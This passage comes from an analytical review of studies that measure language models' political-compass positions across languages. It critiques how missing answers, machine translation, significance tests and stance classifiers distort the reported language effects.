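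The text therefore understates the problem. Llama 8B's 29.3 unusable answers in Russian are 47 percent of the questionnaire, and Aya 32B's 24.8 in Persian are 40 percent. The next table converts the counts to percentages for ten of the languages. It omits the Qwen models, which almost always gave usable answers. Their highest rate of unusable answers was 3 percent, for the 32B model in Russian.

| Unusable answers, percent | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Aya 8B | Aya 32B |
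|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Czech | 8 | 1 | 7 | 24 |
| French | 25 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| German | 19 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Persian | 9 | 4 | 13 | 40 |
| Polish | 23 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Russian | 47 | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Slovenian | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Spanish | 44 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Turkish | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The pattern doesn't fit well with Gurgurov and colleagues' suspicion that the differences come from the amount of training data in each language. Llama 8B gave far more unusable answers in Spanish and French than in Slovenian and Turkish, but of these four, Meta lists only Spanish and French as languages that Llama 3.1 supports. Aya officially supports Persian and Czech, the two languages in which its 32B version did worst, but not Slovenian. Developers train models to decline some political questions, so more training in a language might produce more refusals.

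The paper does not specify how the scoring program treats a missing answer. If it counts the item as zero, the scores move towards the formula's constants, 0.38 on the economic axis and 2.41 on the social axis. A model that would score -4 on both axes with every item answered would score -2.2 on the economic axis and -1.4 on the social axis if 40 percent of its answers were missing, spread evenly over the questionnaire. The missing answers alone would make it appear closer to the centre, especially on the social axis.

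This could explain part of the Persian exception in Aya 32B, and perhaps some of the Polish one. It can't explain the Turkish or Slovenian results, because the models answered nearly all the statements in those languages. The larger models' shift to the left doesn't depend on missing answers either. Llama 8B is missing 17 percent of its answers on average and Llama 70B only 3 percent, so scoring missing answers as zero would exaggerate the difference between them. But the Qwen models shifted in the same direction with almost no answers missing, and in the Aya family the larger model has more missing answers than the smaller one.

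Other researchers avoided the problem by using only models that answered nearly everything. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* compared prompt phrasings on two models, the less compliant of which had missed one of the 62 statements with the instruction used. If Gurgurov and colleagues had allowed an average of at most one missing answer per questionnaire, they would have kept English alone for Llama 8B and Aya 32B, five languages for Aya 8B, ten for Llama 70B, and nearly all the Qwen results.

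### What the significance tests compare

Fourteen languages form 91 pairs. For each model and each axis, Gurgurov and colleagues tested every pair for a statistically significant difference:

| Model | Significant pairs, social axis | Significant pairs, economic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 19 | 2 |
| Llama 70B | 31 | 25 |
| Qwen 8B | 16 | 13 |
| Qwen 14B | 49 | 31 |
| Qwen 32B | 43 | 33 |
| Aya 8B | 28 | 36 |
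| Aya 32B | 53 | 44 |

The larger model in a family usually has more pairs of languages that differ significantly, although Qwen's count on the social axis falls from 49 to 43 between the 14B and 32B versions. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that larger models develop "more finely differentiated ideological representations across languages". But Aya 32B has the most significant pairs of all, even though its languages form a tight cluster on the map and are closer together than Aya 8B's.

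The reason is the test they used, the Mann-Whitney test. It takes the eleven scores from each of two languages, ranks all 22 from lowest to highest, and checks whether one language's scores rank consistently above the other's, regardless of how far apart the scores are. Because the researchers ran 91 of these tests for each axis, they multiplied each p-value by 91, a standard correction for chance findings.

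Each language has eleven scores, so comparing two languages gives 121 pairs of scores. After the correction, a difference is significant only if the language that generally scores higher has the lower score in no more than about 7 of these pairs. If it has the lower score in none of them, the corrected p-value is about 0.007. Many of the paper's results have this value, which means only that the two sets of scores do not overlap.

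Suppose a large model's eleven economic scores range from -4.9 to -4.7 in one language and from -4.6 to -4.4 in another. The ranges don't overlap, so the difference is highly significant, but it is only about 0.3 points, less than a third of the effect of reversing one economic answer. A small model might average -1 in one language and -3 in another, with scores that vary by two points in either direction. That gap is almost seven times as large, but the scores overlap, so the test may find no significant difference. A larger model that responds more consistently to different phrasings will therefore produce more significant differences between pairs of languages, even if its average scores in those languages move closer together. The number of significant pairs also depends on the number of prompts, since a test with a hundred phrasings would detect even smaller gaps.

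The tests rule out chance and the opening phrase as explanations for many of the differences. These differences could still come from the official translations, which never varied, or from missing answers. Of the 19 language pairs for which Llama 8B's scores differ significantly on the social axis, 13 include Russian, Spanish or French, the three languages in which it left the most statements unanswered.

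In Llama 70B, 40 of the 56 significant differences between pairs of languages on the two axes involve Turkish or Slovenian, so most of the variation comes from two outliers. Qwen 32B's social scores split the languages into two groups of seven: English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Bulgarian and Polish in one, and German, Czech, Romanian, Russian, Slovenian, Turkish and Persian in the other. Of its 43 significant pairs, 42 have one language from each group. Neither language family nor the amount of available text explains this split, since German is grouped with Persian and Bulgarian with English.

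The models' French scores differ significantly from their English scores in only 4 of 14 comparisons (seven models, two axes each), and none of the four involve Qwen or Llama 70B. Those two models were given the same official French statements as ChatGPT and Gemini, so the translation alone cannot explain why ChatGPT's and Gemini's French scores were so far from their English ones.

Results in Slovenian differ from those in English most consistently, in 12 of the 14 tests, compared with 8 each for Turkish and Russian, 7 for Persian and 5 for Polish. ChatGPT and Gemini also score further right and less libertarian in Slovenian than in English. The models may handle Slovenian less well, since neither Llama nor Aya officially supports it. But a peculiarity of the official Slovenian translation could also cause such differences, because all nine models answered the same statements.

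## Thirty-three languages and fifty assigned nationalities

The Political Compass Test has no official translation in several of the world's largest languages, including Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, included these languages by running the questionnaire through Google Translate. They tested 15 models in the official languages of the 50 most populous countries, 33 languages in all. In some tests they also told the model it was a citizen of one of these countries, to compare the effect of the prompt language with that of a stated nationality.

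The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two from Mistral, three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, three of Llama 3 and five of Qwen 2.5.

### Three conditions

In the nationality condition, the prompt was in English and opened with a phrase such as "As an Italian citizen". Each model took the test 50 times, once per nationality. In the language condition, the instructions, statements and answer options were all in one of the 33 languages, and the prompt named no nationality. The third condition combined the two, for example by asking a model to answer in Italian as an Italian citizen. Because some countries have several official languages, there were 67 combinations, 14 of them in English.

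The models had to choose one of the usual four answers to each statement. If a model's reply didn't match any of them, the program showed it the earlier exchange and asked again, up to five times. Helwe and colleagues collected up to five valid answers to each statement and kept the most frequent one. If even one of the 62 statements had no valid answer, they discarded the whole test. This procedure avoids coordinates based on incomplete questionnaires, but it leaves one coordinate per combination and no measure of how much it would vary if the test were repeated.

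When assigned a nationality in English, the models completed 745 of 750 tests. In the language condition, each model completed the test in between 14 (Mistral 7B) and 28 of the 33 languages. None completed it in Afrikaans or Tsonga. Some of the failures can't be due to a weak command of the language, since GPT-4o completed the French test with no assigned nationality and as a French citizen, but not as a Canadian, Congolese or Ivorian citizen.

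### How far the placements spread

To measure how much a model moves, Helwe and colleagues averaged its coordinates within a condition to find its centre. They then calculated the straight-line distance from each placement to that centre and averaged the distances:

distance = √((economic score − economic centre)² + (social score − social centre)²)

GPT-4o's centre in the language condition is at -2.99 on the economic axis and -3.41 on the social axis. Its French placement (-6.63, -6.97) is 5.1 compass points from that centre, and its Chinese placement (1.00, 4.67) is 9.0 points from it. The table gives the average distances for the smallest and largest model of each family.

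| Model | Nationality, in English | Language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.55 | 3.75 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o | 1.25 | 3.41 | 2.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.70 | 2.19 | 2.82 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.06 | 2.89 | 2.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 2.95 | 2.58 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.28 | 3.63 | 3.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.20 | 2.66 | 3.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.27 | 3.80 | 3.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.18 | 2.91 | 3.28 |
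| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.48 | 3.51 | 2.82 |
| Average of all 15 | 1.24 | 3.15 | 3.00 |

Every model's placements spread further when the language changes than when the assigned nationality changes, on average about two and a half times as far. Helwe and colleagues also conclude that smaller models have a more stable ideology. Across languages, the smallest model in a family does move less than the largest, except in the GPT family. Across nationalities, the pattern is weaker, and the Mistral family reverses it too.

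They also compared complete sets of answers with a significance test. Changing only the language produced a significant difference in 56 percent of cases, and adding a nationality without changing the language did so in 23 percent. The appendix doesn't support these figures. It lists the significant pairs for each comparison, but the two lists are identical for GPT-4o and Mistral 7B. Both lists include Thai, although these models gave the same answers in Thai with and without the nationality, so at least one list must be wrong.

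### Models that gave the same answer throughout

The individual placements of four of the models, listed here, show where the large spread across languages comes from. A dash means the model did not complete the test.

| Language (economic, social) | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | -4.50, -5.44 | -3.25, -3.08 | -4.50, -4.15 | 0.25, -3.13 |
| Spanish | -5.13, -5.28 | -6.88, -6.21 | -6.13, -5.13 | -1.25, -2.36 |
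| French | -6.63, -6.97 | -5.38, -3.38 | -7.00, -5.59 | 0.38, 2.41 |
| Arabic | -5.63, -6.31 | -6.88, -4.77 | -0.50, -2.46 | 0.00, -4.41 |
| Chinese | 1.00, 4.67 | -2.50, 2.21 | 1.25, 4.41 | 0.63, 2.67 |
| German | – | -0.25, 4.46 | 0.25, 4.46 | 0.38, 2.41 |
| Polish | -0.25, -2.41 | – | -0.25, -2.41 | -0.25, -2.46 |
| Japanese | -0.25, -3.49 | 0.00, -3.74 | -0.25, -3.28 | -0.25, -2.41 |

All 14 models that completed the test in Thai scored (0.00, -4.36), because they strongly disagreed with every statement. Helwe and colleagues noticed this and suspected the translation. They call it the only behaviour that all the models share, but less extreme versions of it appear throughout the rest of their results. Three other scores also recur, identical to two decimal places, across unrelated models and languages. One is (0.00, 4.36), the mirror image of the Thai score, which must come from answering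 "strongly agree" to every statement. The other two, (0.38, 2.41) and (-0.25, -2.41), almost certainly come from answering "agree" to every statement and "disagree" to every statement, respectively.

In the language condition, 57 of the 360 published placements match one of these four points exactly, and many others are close. Only one of the 745 tests in English with an assigned nationality matches one. Much of the spread across languages therefore arises because a model sometimes gives the same answer to nearly every question, which moves it from its usual left-libertarian position to or near one of these points.

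German is the clearest case after Thai. Fourteen models completed the test in German, and all of them scored between 2.4 and 4.7 on the authoritarian side, with economic scores near zero. ChatGPT and Gemini scored clearly libertarian with the official German translation, so the language itself is unlikely to be the cause. Adding "German citizen" to the German prompt moved Qwen 72B from (0.25, 4.46) to (-4.38, -3.79). The assigned nationality seems unlikely to have made the model eight points more libertarian. More likely, the longer prompt avoided a problem with the shorter one, perhaps in the translated answer options.

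Without the languages that have such problems, the language effect is no larger than the nationality effect for three of the four models. Recomputed for English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish alone, the average distance is about 1.1 points for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 72B, and 1.8 for Llama 70B. The nationality distances for these models were 1.25, 1.55, 1.48 and 1.27. An average over only five points slightly understates the spread, because each point shifts the centre towards itself. These five languages are also closely related and have plenty of training text.

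The same problem may explain why small models look stable. Gemma 2B's economic score is within 1.25 points of zero in 26 of the 27 languages it completed, including English, so it has little room to move closer to zero when the language changes. Gemma 27B has a clear economic position in some languages and none in others, so its scores range widely, from -7.50 in Spanish to 0.38 in Urdu.

### Language and translation quality vary together

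Levy Yeyati and colleagues raise the main objection to the design, that it cannot separate differences between languages from differences introduced by machine translation. Google Translate and the models both tend to perform worse in languages with little text on the web, so either could cause a strange score in Sesotho.

Helwe and colleagues checked whether each model could work in a language. The model translated an English text into the language and back, and a second program compared the result with the original. If the similarity was below 80 percent, they did not test the model in that language. Their example text is one plain sentence about checking whether a model supports a language. A model can pass with such a sentence and still misread a statement about protectionism or inheritable disabilities. The check also doesn't test Google's translation of the questionnaire, since the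 model translates a different text.

They relied on the questionnaire's prompts being simple enough to translate without much change. Nine of the 32 languages other than English have an official version, so they could have compared scores from the official versions with scores from their translations, but they report no such comparison. Levy Yeyati and colleagues later tried a second translation in Spanish and French.

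### Adapting to a country or reacting to wording

A ratio of two and a half would not show that language matters more than nationality, even if all the translations were perfect. Naming a nationality adds a few words to an English prompt, while changing the language replaces every word in it. If a model's answers depended only on wording, they would also shift more when the language changed.

GPT-4o's score on the social axis shifts in opposite directions when it is assigned an Arab nationality and when it is prompted in Arabic. In English, it scores -5.44 with no nationality, -1.38 as an Egyptian citizen and 0.62 as a Saudi citizen. In Arabic with no nationality, it scores -6.31, slightly more libertarian than in English. If the model treated Arabic as a sign that the user lives in an Arab country and adapted to that country, both shifts should have been in the same direction.

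Combining the two conditions confirms that an assigned nationality can change a model's score considerably within one language, depending on the country. Helwe and colleagues paired Arabic with eight nationalities, and each moved GPT-4o's social score towards the authoritarian end, by between 2.4 points (Sudanese) and 5.9 (Saudi). In Spanish, making the model a citizen of Spain, Mexico, Colombia, Argentina or Venezuela moved that score by less than a point.

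GPT-4o's score of 4.67 on the social axis in Chinese may reflect a tendency to agree with the test's statements rather than adaptation to an authoritarian state. The score is close to what a model would get by answering "strongly agree" to every statement. When GPT-4o answers in English as a Chinese citizen, it scores only -1.85. The models' German scores also look similar to their Chinese ones, and German politics is not a plausible explanation for those.

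Two studies of cultural values, rather than political positions, suggest that models respond to language differently. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) measured how individualist or collectivist models' answers were. With the country held fixed, switching from English to the local language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's less collectivist. A third model's answers followed the stated country regardless of language. If language were only a cue to the country, Claude's and Gemini's answers should have shifted in the same direction.

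Even a shift in the expected direction may reproduce a stereotype of a country rather than its people's views. Helwe and colleagues left the comparison with real populations to future work. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' answers on moral and social values with those of American and Chinese survey respondents. On these questions, the models' answers were closer to the Americans', but prompting in Chinese or telling the model that it was from China moved them towards the Chinese respondents' answers.

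### The same benchmark with free-text answers

*Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) reused the 50-country benchmark with other models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and small models from Mistral and DeepSeek. Some of the same researchers had already worked on *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025). The prompts in the 2026 paper asked for an honest opinion in two or three sentences, in the language of the prompt. The paper describes the statements as human-translated and cites Helwe and colleagues, but they used Google Translate.

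A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, estimated how well each free-text answer fitted the four levels of agreement. Nadeem and colleagues took the level with the highest confidence and multiplied that confidence by 10 for a strong answer or 5 for a moderate one, with a minus sign for disagreement. A reply that the classifier labels "strongly disagree" with a confidence of 0.8 thus scores -8, and one that it labels "agree" with the same confidence scores 4. The stance score for a language is the mean over all 62 statements. These are the results for ten of the 32 languages, apparently from the DeepSeek model:

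| Language | Mean stance | 95% interval | Mean after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | -2.49 | -3.35 to -1.59 | -0.78 |
| Persian | -2.17 | -3.00 to -1.30 | -0.68 |
| Arabic | -1.55 | -2.43 to -0.60 | -0.52 |
| English | -1.10 | -2.07 to -0.04 | -0.37 |
| German | -0.71 | -1.58 to 0.16 | -0.24 |
| Spanish | -0.03 | -0.97 to 0.86 | -0.01 |
| Northern Sotho | 1.22 | 0.57 to 1.85 | 0.40 |
| Thai | 1.36 | 0.52 to 2.17 | 0.46 |
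| Tsonga | 1.82 | 1.23 to 2.39 | 0.61 |
| Zulu | 2.62 | 1.88 to 3.32 | 0.90 |

The mean combines the economic and social statements into one number, so it is not a point on the compass, although the scale also runs from -10 to 10. Nadeem and colleagues read negative values as left or libertarian and positive ones as right or authoritarian, but they don't describe reversing the sign for statements where agreement is the left-wing answer. Without that step, the score measures how much a model agrees with the statements in general. That would also explain why the highest scores are in African languages that a small model is likely to handle badly.

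The intervals come from a bootstrap. The program draws 62 statements at random from the questionnaire, allowing repeats, and averages their scores. It does this many times, and the interval covers the middle 95 percent of the averages. This shows how much the mean depends on which statements are in the test. The interval doesn't account for translation errors, a classifier that is less accurate in Zulu than in English, or differences between repeated runs.

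For 18 of the 32 languages, the interval includes zero. As with a central compass score, this doesn't mean the model is neutral. The English and Spanish intervals overlap, but this doesn't show that the model answers similarly in both languages. Since both tests use the same 62 statements, it is better to take the difference on each statement, average the differences over the questionnaire, and compute an interval for that average. The intervals for Tsonga and Northern Sotho are among the narrowest, which means only that their scores varied less from one statement to the next. A model that mildly agreed with everything would also have a very narrow interval.

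The two studies contradict each other on Thai. Every model that Helwe and colleagues tested in Thai strongly disagreed with every statement, but here the Thai mean is clearly positive. The studies used different models, but if the Thai statements were the same, the earlier result probably came from the translated answer options, which free-text answers don't need. Nadeem and colleagues describe German answers as progressive and English ones as slightly conservative, especially on economics, yet the English mean in the table is more negative than the German one.

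They also propose Cross-Lingual Alignment Steering, a method for reducing the differences. It maps a model's internal activations in each language onto those for English, then shifts them all in one common direction while the model is answering, less strongly where the model is uncertain. With steering, most of the means shrink to about a third of their former size (last column of the table). Because the score depends on the classifier's confidence, vaguer answers could produce part of that reduction.

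## Free-text answers in the languages of Pakistan

*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* also scores free-text answers in Urdu, Pakistan's national language, and in four regional languages (Punjabi, Pashto, Sindhi and Balochi). Native speakers translated the 62 Political Compass statements without Google Translate.

The researchers tested thirteen models. Ten write text, including several GPT models, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other three, BERT-large and two versions of XLM-RoBERTa, are encoders, an older type of model that analyses text but does not write it, so the researchers had them classify the statements instead.

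### From a written opinion to a coordinate

Each model was asked for its "complete opinion" about a statement in the language of the test. It answered once, with randomness in its output turned off.

The researchers then used mDeBERTa, a small open program, to classify each answer in its original language. It was trained on natural language inference, or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It took the statement and the answer joined together and divided its confidence among four labels, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The researchers scored the label with the highest confidence by multiplying that confidence by ten for a strong answer and by five for a moderate one, a rule that Nadeem and colleagues later reused.

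They then converted the score back into one of the four answers and entered it on the official Political Compass website. Scores above a threshold became "strongly agree", lower positive scores became "agree", and negative scores followed the same rule in reverse. The paper does not give the threshold. If it was 5, an answer labelled "strongly disagree" with a confidence of 0.45 would score -4.5 and be entered as "disagree". A firm answer would then count as a mild one if the classifier handled the language poorly and so had low confidence in its label.

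The paper is also inconsistent about the classifier's training. One appendix describes further training on translated Political Compass examples, while the next calls the classifier zero-shot, meaning it had no training on this task.

### What the native speakers checked

Three native speakers of each language translated every statement independently and then agreed on a final version. The paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99 for the translations, where 1 is perfect agreement between raters. But the raters judged whether the language was correct and whether the sentence made sense, and a mistranslation can meet both criteria. For example, the published Pashto version of the statement that controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment uses *iflas*, a word for bankruptcy or poverty, in place of inflation. The researchers list the lack of back-translation as a limitation.

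The researchers do not report that speakers of any of the five languages checked the stance labels. They chose mDeBERTa over two alternatives after pilot tests, but give no accuracy figures. Some of the published answers would be hard for a person to label. When asked in Balochi whether it would always support its country, right or wrong, Claude replied that the issue of the Baloch nation was complex. The classifier had no label for neutral or irrelevant answers, so it had to assign even this reply a level of agreement.

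Other replies to the same statement suggest that models do sometimes change their position between languages. GPT-4 agreed in Pashto and called supporting one's country a national duty, but rejected unconditional support in Balochi. DeepSeek criticised unconditional support in all five languages.

A separate analysis examined framing, the way a text presents an issue. Four models wrote roughly 440,000 news headlines for and against positions on eleven topics, including blasphemy laws and the death penalty, and native speakers checked a sample of the text. GPT-3.5 sorted the headlines by theme, and other programs identified the people and institutions named and the tone towards them. On the death penalty, Claude and Gemini relied on moral arguments, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek more often wrote about policy. A coordinate can't capture these differences in style. But the prompts told the models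 which side to take, so the headlines can't confirm the models' own positions.

### The placements

The table gives the economic and social coordinates of all thirteen models. The averages cover only the ten that write text.

| Model | Urdu | Balochi | Pashto | Punjabi | Sindhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.50, -0.10 | 1.38, 1.03 | -0.13, 2.10 | 1.38, 1.95 | 1.00, 1.49 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | -2.38, -1.54 | 2.88, 0.97 | -1.63, 0.26 | -2.13, -0.21 | 1.13, -0.05 |
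| GPT-4 | -1.00, -1.23 | 1.25, 2.10 | 0.13, 2.00 | 1.75, 1.08 | 2.38, 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | -1.75, -1.03 | 2.38, 1.08 | -1.13, -0.97 | -1.50, -2.26 | 0.13, -1.03 |
| o1-mini | 0.75, -0.82 | -0.13, -0.21 | 1.13, -0.56 | 0.00, -1.23 | 1.63, -0.31 |
| o1-preview | -1.13, -0.92 | 1.50, -0.62 | -1.38, 0.51 | 1.38, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.25, -1.79 | -1.00, 1.59 | -2.63, -0.26 | 1.13, 0.15 | 0.00, 0.72 |
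| Gemini 1.5 Pro | -0.75, -2.10 | 1.75, 0.77 | -0.13, -1.03 | -1.00, 0.31 | -0.25, -1.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.50, 1.23 | 1.50, 1.23 | 0.00, -0.41 | -1.00, 0.31 | -0.75, -2.26 |
| DeepSeek Chat | -1.00, -1.23 | -2.13, 1.64 | -1.00, 0.87 | -0.25, -0.05 | 0.38, -1.28 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 1.50, 0.31 | -0.13, 1.69 | 2.00, -0.62 | 2.38, -0.15 | 1.75, -0.51 |
| BERT-large | 0.50, -0.62 | 0.00, 1.28 | 2.00, -0.51 | 1.63, -0.46 | 1.75, -0.56 |
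| XLM-RoBERTa-base | 1.88, -0.21 | 1.75, 0.97 | 1.38, -0.41 | 1.63, 0.31 | 1.63, -0.21 |
| Average of ten | -0.40, -0.95 | 0.94, 0.96 | -0.68, 0.25 | -0.02, 0.04 | 0.64, -0.27 |

The researchers conclude that most models are on the libertarian left, but only 15 of the 65 placements fall there. They describe the Sindhi results as consistently libertarian-left, although only Gemini and Mistral score there in Sindhi. They also describe Claude as the most libertarian model, yet it scores on the authoritarian side in three of the five languages.

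On average, the ten models score 1.2 points less libertarian in the regional languages than in Urdu, and 0.6 points further right. Balochi differs most from Urdu. Twelve of the thirteen models score less libertarian in Balochi, and Mistral's social score doesn't change. The twelve include all three encoders, which express no opinions of their own, so the encoders' shift must come from the translated statements or from how the software handles Balochi. The same cause could affect the other models.

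For English, the researchers used the original wording of the test. They published the results for four models alongside a second set of scores in the other languages:

| Model | English | Urdu | Balochi | Pashto | Punjabi | Sindhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.75, -0.62 | -0.25, -1.18 | -2.38, -0.46 | -0.25, -1.13 | 0.00, 0.51 | 1.00, -0.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | -2.25, -0.62 | -0.75, -2.92 | -0.50, -0.62 | 0.38, -2.00 | -1.00, -0.87 | 1.75, -2.31 |
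| Mistral 7B | -1.63, -1.18 | 0.38, 0.62 | 0.25, 0.56 | -1.50, -1.95 | -0.63, -1.18 | 1.88, -0.97 |
| DeepSeek Chat | -2.75, -0.97 | 0.00, -0.46 | 0.50, 0.26 | -0.25, -0.21 | 0.50, 2.28 | 0.75, 0.00 |

Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek score further right in all five languages than in English, but GPT-4 Turbo scores further left in four of them. The paper also reports a shift towards authoritarian positions in the regional languages. On average, these four models score about a point less libertarian in Punjabi and Balochi than in English, but slightly more libertarian in Pashto and Sindhi.

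The two sets of scores differ, and the paper does not explain why. GPT-4 Turbo's economic score in Balochi is 2.88 in one set and -2.38 in the other. For these four models, a model's score in a given language differs between the two sets by an average of 1.5 points on the economic axis and 1.1 on the social axis. Within the first set, a model's scores in two different languages differ by an average of 1.7 points on the economic axis and 1.5 on the social axis. Changing the language therefore makes little more difference than switching between sets.

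### How a classifier can create a language shift

Suppose a model gives the same answers in English and Balochi, and an error-free classifier would place it at -4 on the economic axis and -5 on the social axis. The real classifier labels 90 percent of the English answers correctly but only 40 percent of the Balochi ones, and picks a label at random for the rest. Random labels average zero on both axes, so the expected English score is (-3.6, -4.5) and the expected Balochi score is (-1.6, -2.0). The model appears 2 points further right and 2.5 points less libertarian in Balochi, although its answers are the same.

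Errors in one direction can make this worse. If the classifier assigned "agree" to every Balochi answer it misread, the expected score would be about (-1.4, -0.6), because agreeing with everything gives an authoritarian score on the social axis.

The classifier is probably more accurate in some of the five languages than in others. Its model card, Hugging Face's *Multilingual mDeBERTa-v3-base-mnli-xnli*, describes it as usable in 100 languages but names only fifteen, which include Urdu and none of the other four. Microsoft, which developed the underlying model, trained it on English examples of the inference task and tested it in the same fifteen languages. Its accuracy was 88.2 percent in English and 72.4 percent in Urdu, the lowest of the fifteen. The version used in the Pakistani study was further trained on translated examples, so its gap may be smaller.

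The classifier's confidence in the Pakistani study also supports this. For Mistral's answers, it averaged 0.64 in English and between 0.51 and 0.60 in the other languages. For Gemini's, it fell from 0.84 in English to between 0.52 and 0.58 in the others. GPT-4 Turbo is an exception, because the classifier was more confident about its answers in Urdu than in English. These figures are not fully reliable, because they are identical for Gemini and DeepSeek in English, and for GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek in Balochi.

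The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may misclassify expressions of disagreement or ambiguity in languages such as Urdu and Balochi. Their main evidence that the method is robust comes from repeating the test with five different instructions. Any two instructions led to the same agree-or-disagree label for 68 to 95 percent of the statements. But the same classifier labeled all the answers, so an error it made every time would count as a match. All five instructions also told the model to state "Agree" or "Disagree", which makes an answer much easier to classify than the open-ended opinion requested in the main prompt.

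They also argue that the models keep roughly the same order from one language to another. This conflicts with the first table, where GPT-4 Turbo is the furthest left of all thirteen models in Urdu and Punjabi but the furthest right in Balochi. They argue as well that Urdu answers lean liberal and Pashto and Balochi answers lean conservative, in line with the politics of each language's speakers. A classifier that tends to mistake unclear Balochi answers for agreement would produce a similar result.

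The scores could even come from mostly random labels. The 50 placements of the ten text-writing models average 0.1 on the economic axis and 0.0 on the social axis, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.2 points. Entirely random answers would also average zero, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.2. The models' written answers are clearly not random, so the scoring probably loses much of the information in them. This seems to happen in English too, where GPT-4 Turbo scores close to the centre, although forced-choice tests place similar models far into the libertarian left.

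The researchers measure bias as distance from the centre, and report that models adapted to Urdu are less biased. By that measure, random errors in classification would also make a strongly left-libertarian model look less biased.

### Bangla and Nepali answers translated into English

Two earlier studies of South Asian languages translated the models' answers into English and then applied an English classifier to them. *Assessing Political Inclination of Bangla Language Models* (Thapa, Maratha and colleagues, 2023) tested five models. Three native speakers translated the statements and three others checked them. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) scored 1.63 on the economic axis and 2.72 on the social axis, and the smaller GPT-3 ada scored 0.75 and 1.64. A Bangla version of GPT-2 scored 0.50 and -1.90.

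The other two were fill-mask models, which predict the missing word in a sentence, here one like "I ___ with this statement". BanglaBERT scored near the centre. Multilingual BERT scored 0.38 and 4.15, close to the result for strongly agreeing with every statement. Thapa and colleagues attribute its authoritarian score to older training text, but a preference for the word "agree" would be a simpler explanation. As *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* notes, the study included no robustness tests. It also had no English comparison, so it can't show whether scores shift with language.

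Thapa, Rauniyar and colleagues (2024), in *Which Side Are You On?*, repeated the procedure in Nepali with a larger set of models. Two native speakers translated the statements and three validated them. Google Translate turned the answers into English, and the researchers reviewed these translations by hand. Three of the five fill-mask models scored exactly (0.38, 2.41), the result for answering "agree" throughout. The larger models scored very differently from the same models in the Pakistani study:

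| Model | Nepali | Urdu | Balochi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | -1.38, -5.44 | -1.00, -1.23 | 1.25, 2.10 |
| GPT-4o | -2.38, -5.03 | -1.75, -1.03 | 2.38, 1.08 |
| o1-preview | -2.00, -5.38 | -1.13, -0.92 | 1.50, -0.62 |
| o1-mini | -6.25, -3.44 | 0.75, -0.82 | -0.13, -0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | -2.63, -4.87 | -0.75, -2.10 | 1.75, 0.77 |

On average, these five models score 3.6 points more libertarian in Nepali than in Urdu. The different classifiers seem a more likely cause than a political difference between the languages, because the Nepali scores resemble the usual English ones and the Pakistani study's own English scores do not. The prompts and translations also differed. To test these explanations, researchers could translate the Urdu and Balochi answers into English, run the English classifier on them, and have native speakers label a sample of the originals.

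## Party statements in five Western European languages: almost no difference

The scores in Urdu and Balochi depend on one answer per statement, sorted by a program that may have handled the languages badly. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2026) uses much better data, with more than 2,000 answers from models to each statement in each of five languages: German, English, French, Spanish and Italian. It reports no significant difference in the models' overall left-right position between English and any of the other four languages.

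The researchers started from the fact that political views differ across Europe. In a 2023 Pew survey, average left-right positions varied considerably between countries. A model might reproduce these differences by giving different answers in each language, or it might give the same answers in every language.

### The 239 statements

The statements come from ProbVAA, a dataset presented in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) and compiled from voting advice applications for parliamentary elections between 2021 and 2023. It has 60 statements from Switzerland, 38 from Germany, 37 from Hungary, 30 each from Italy and the Netherlands, 24 from Spain and 20 from Poland. They are more concrete than most compass statements. For example, one proposes a voting age of 16, and another proposes higher taxes on air traffic.

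Weeber and colleagues score the answers on eight policy issues instead of computing party agreement scores. Ceron and colleagues took these issues from the Swiss application Smartvote. Three annotators decided which issues each statement concerns and whether agreeing with it supports or opposes the policy. The last column of the table gives the agreement between annotators as Fleiss' kappa.

| Policy issue | Leaning | Statements | Kappa |
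|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | left | 32 | 0.79 |
| Expanded social welfare state | left | 38 | 0.72 |
| Liberal society | left | 44 | 0.73 |
| Open foreign policy | left | 25 | 0.85 |
| Law and order | right | 19 | 0.58 |
| Liberal economic policy | right | 55 | 0.78 |
| Restrictive financial policy | right | 29 | 0.65 |
| Restrictive migration policy | right | 16 | 0.88 |

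Some statements concern several issues, and 46 of the 239 concern none.

All the English statements are translations that Ceron and colleagues produced with DeepL, and native speakers checked a sample of 20. A peculiarity of the English version could therefore make the English results differ from those in all four other languages. The German wording is original for 98 statements, the Italian for 90, the French for 60 and the Spanish for 24. Weeber and colleagues do not say who translated the other statements into these languages.

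### Six models out of fifteen

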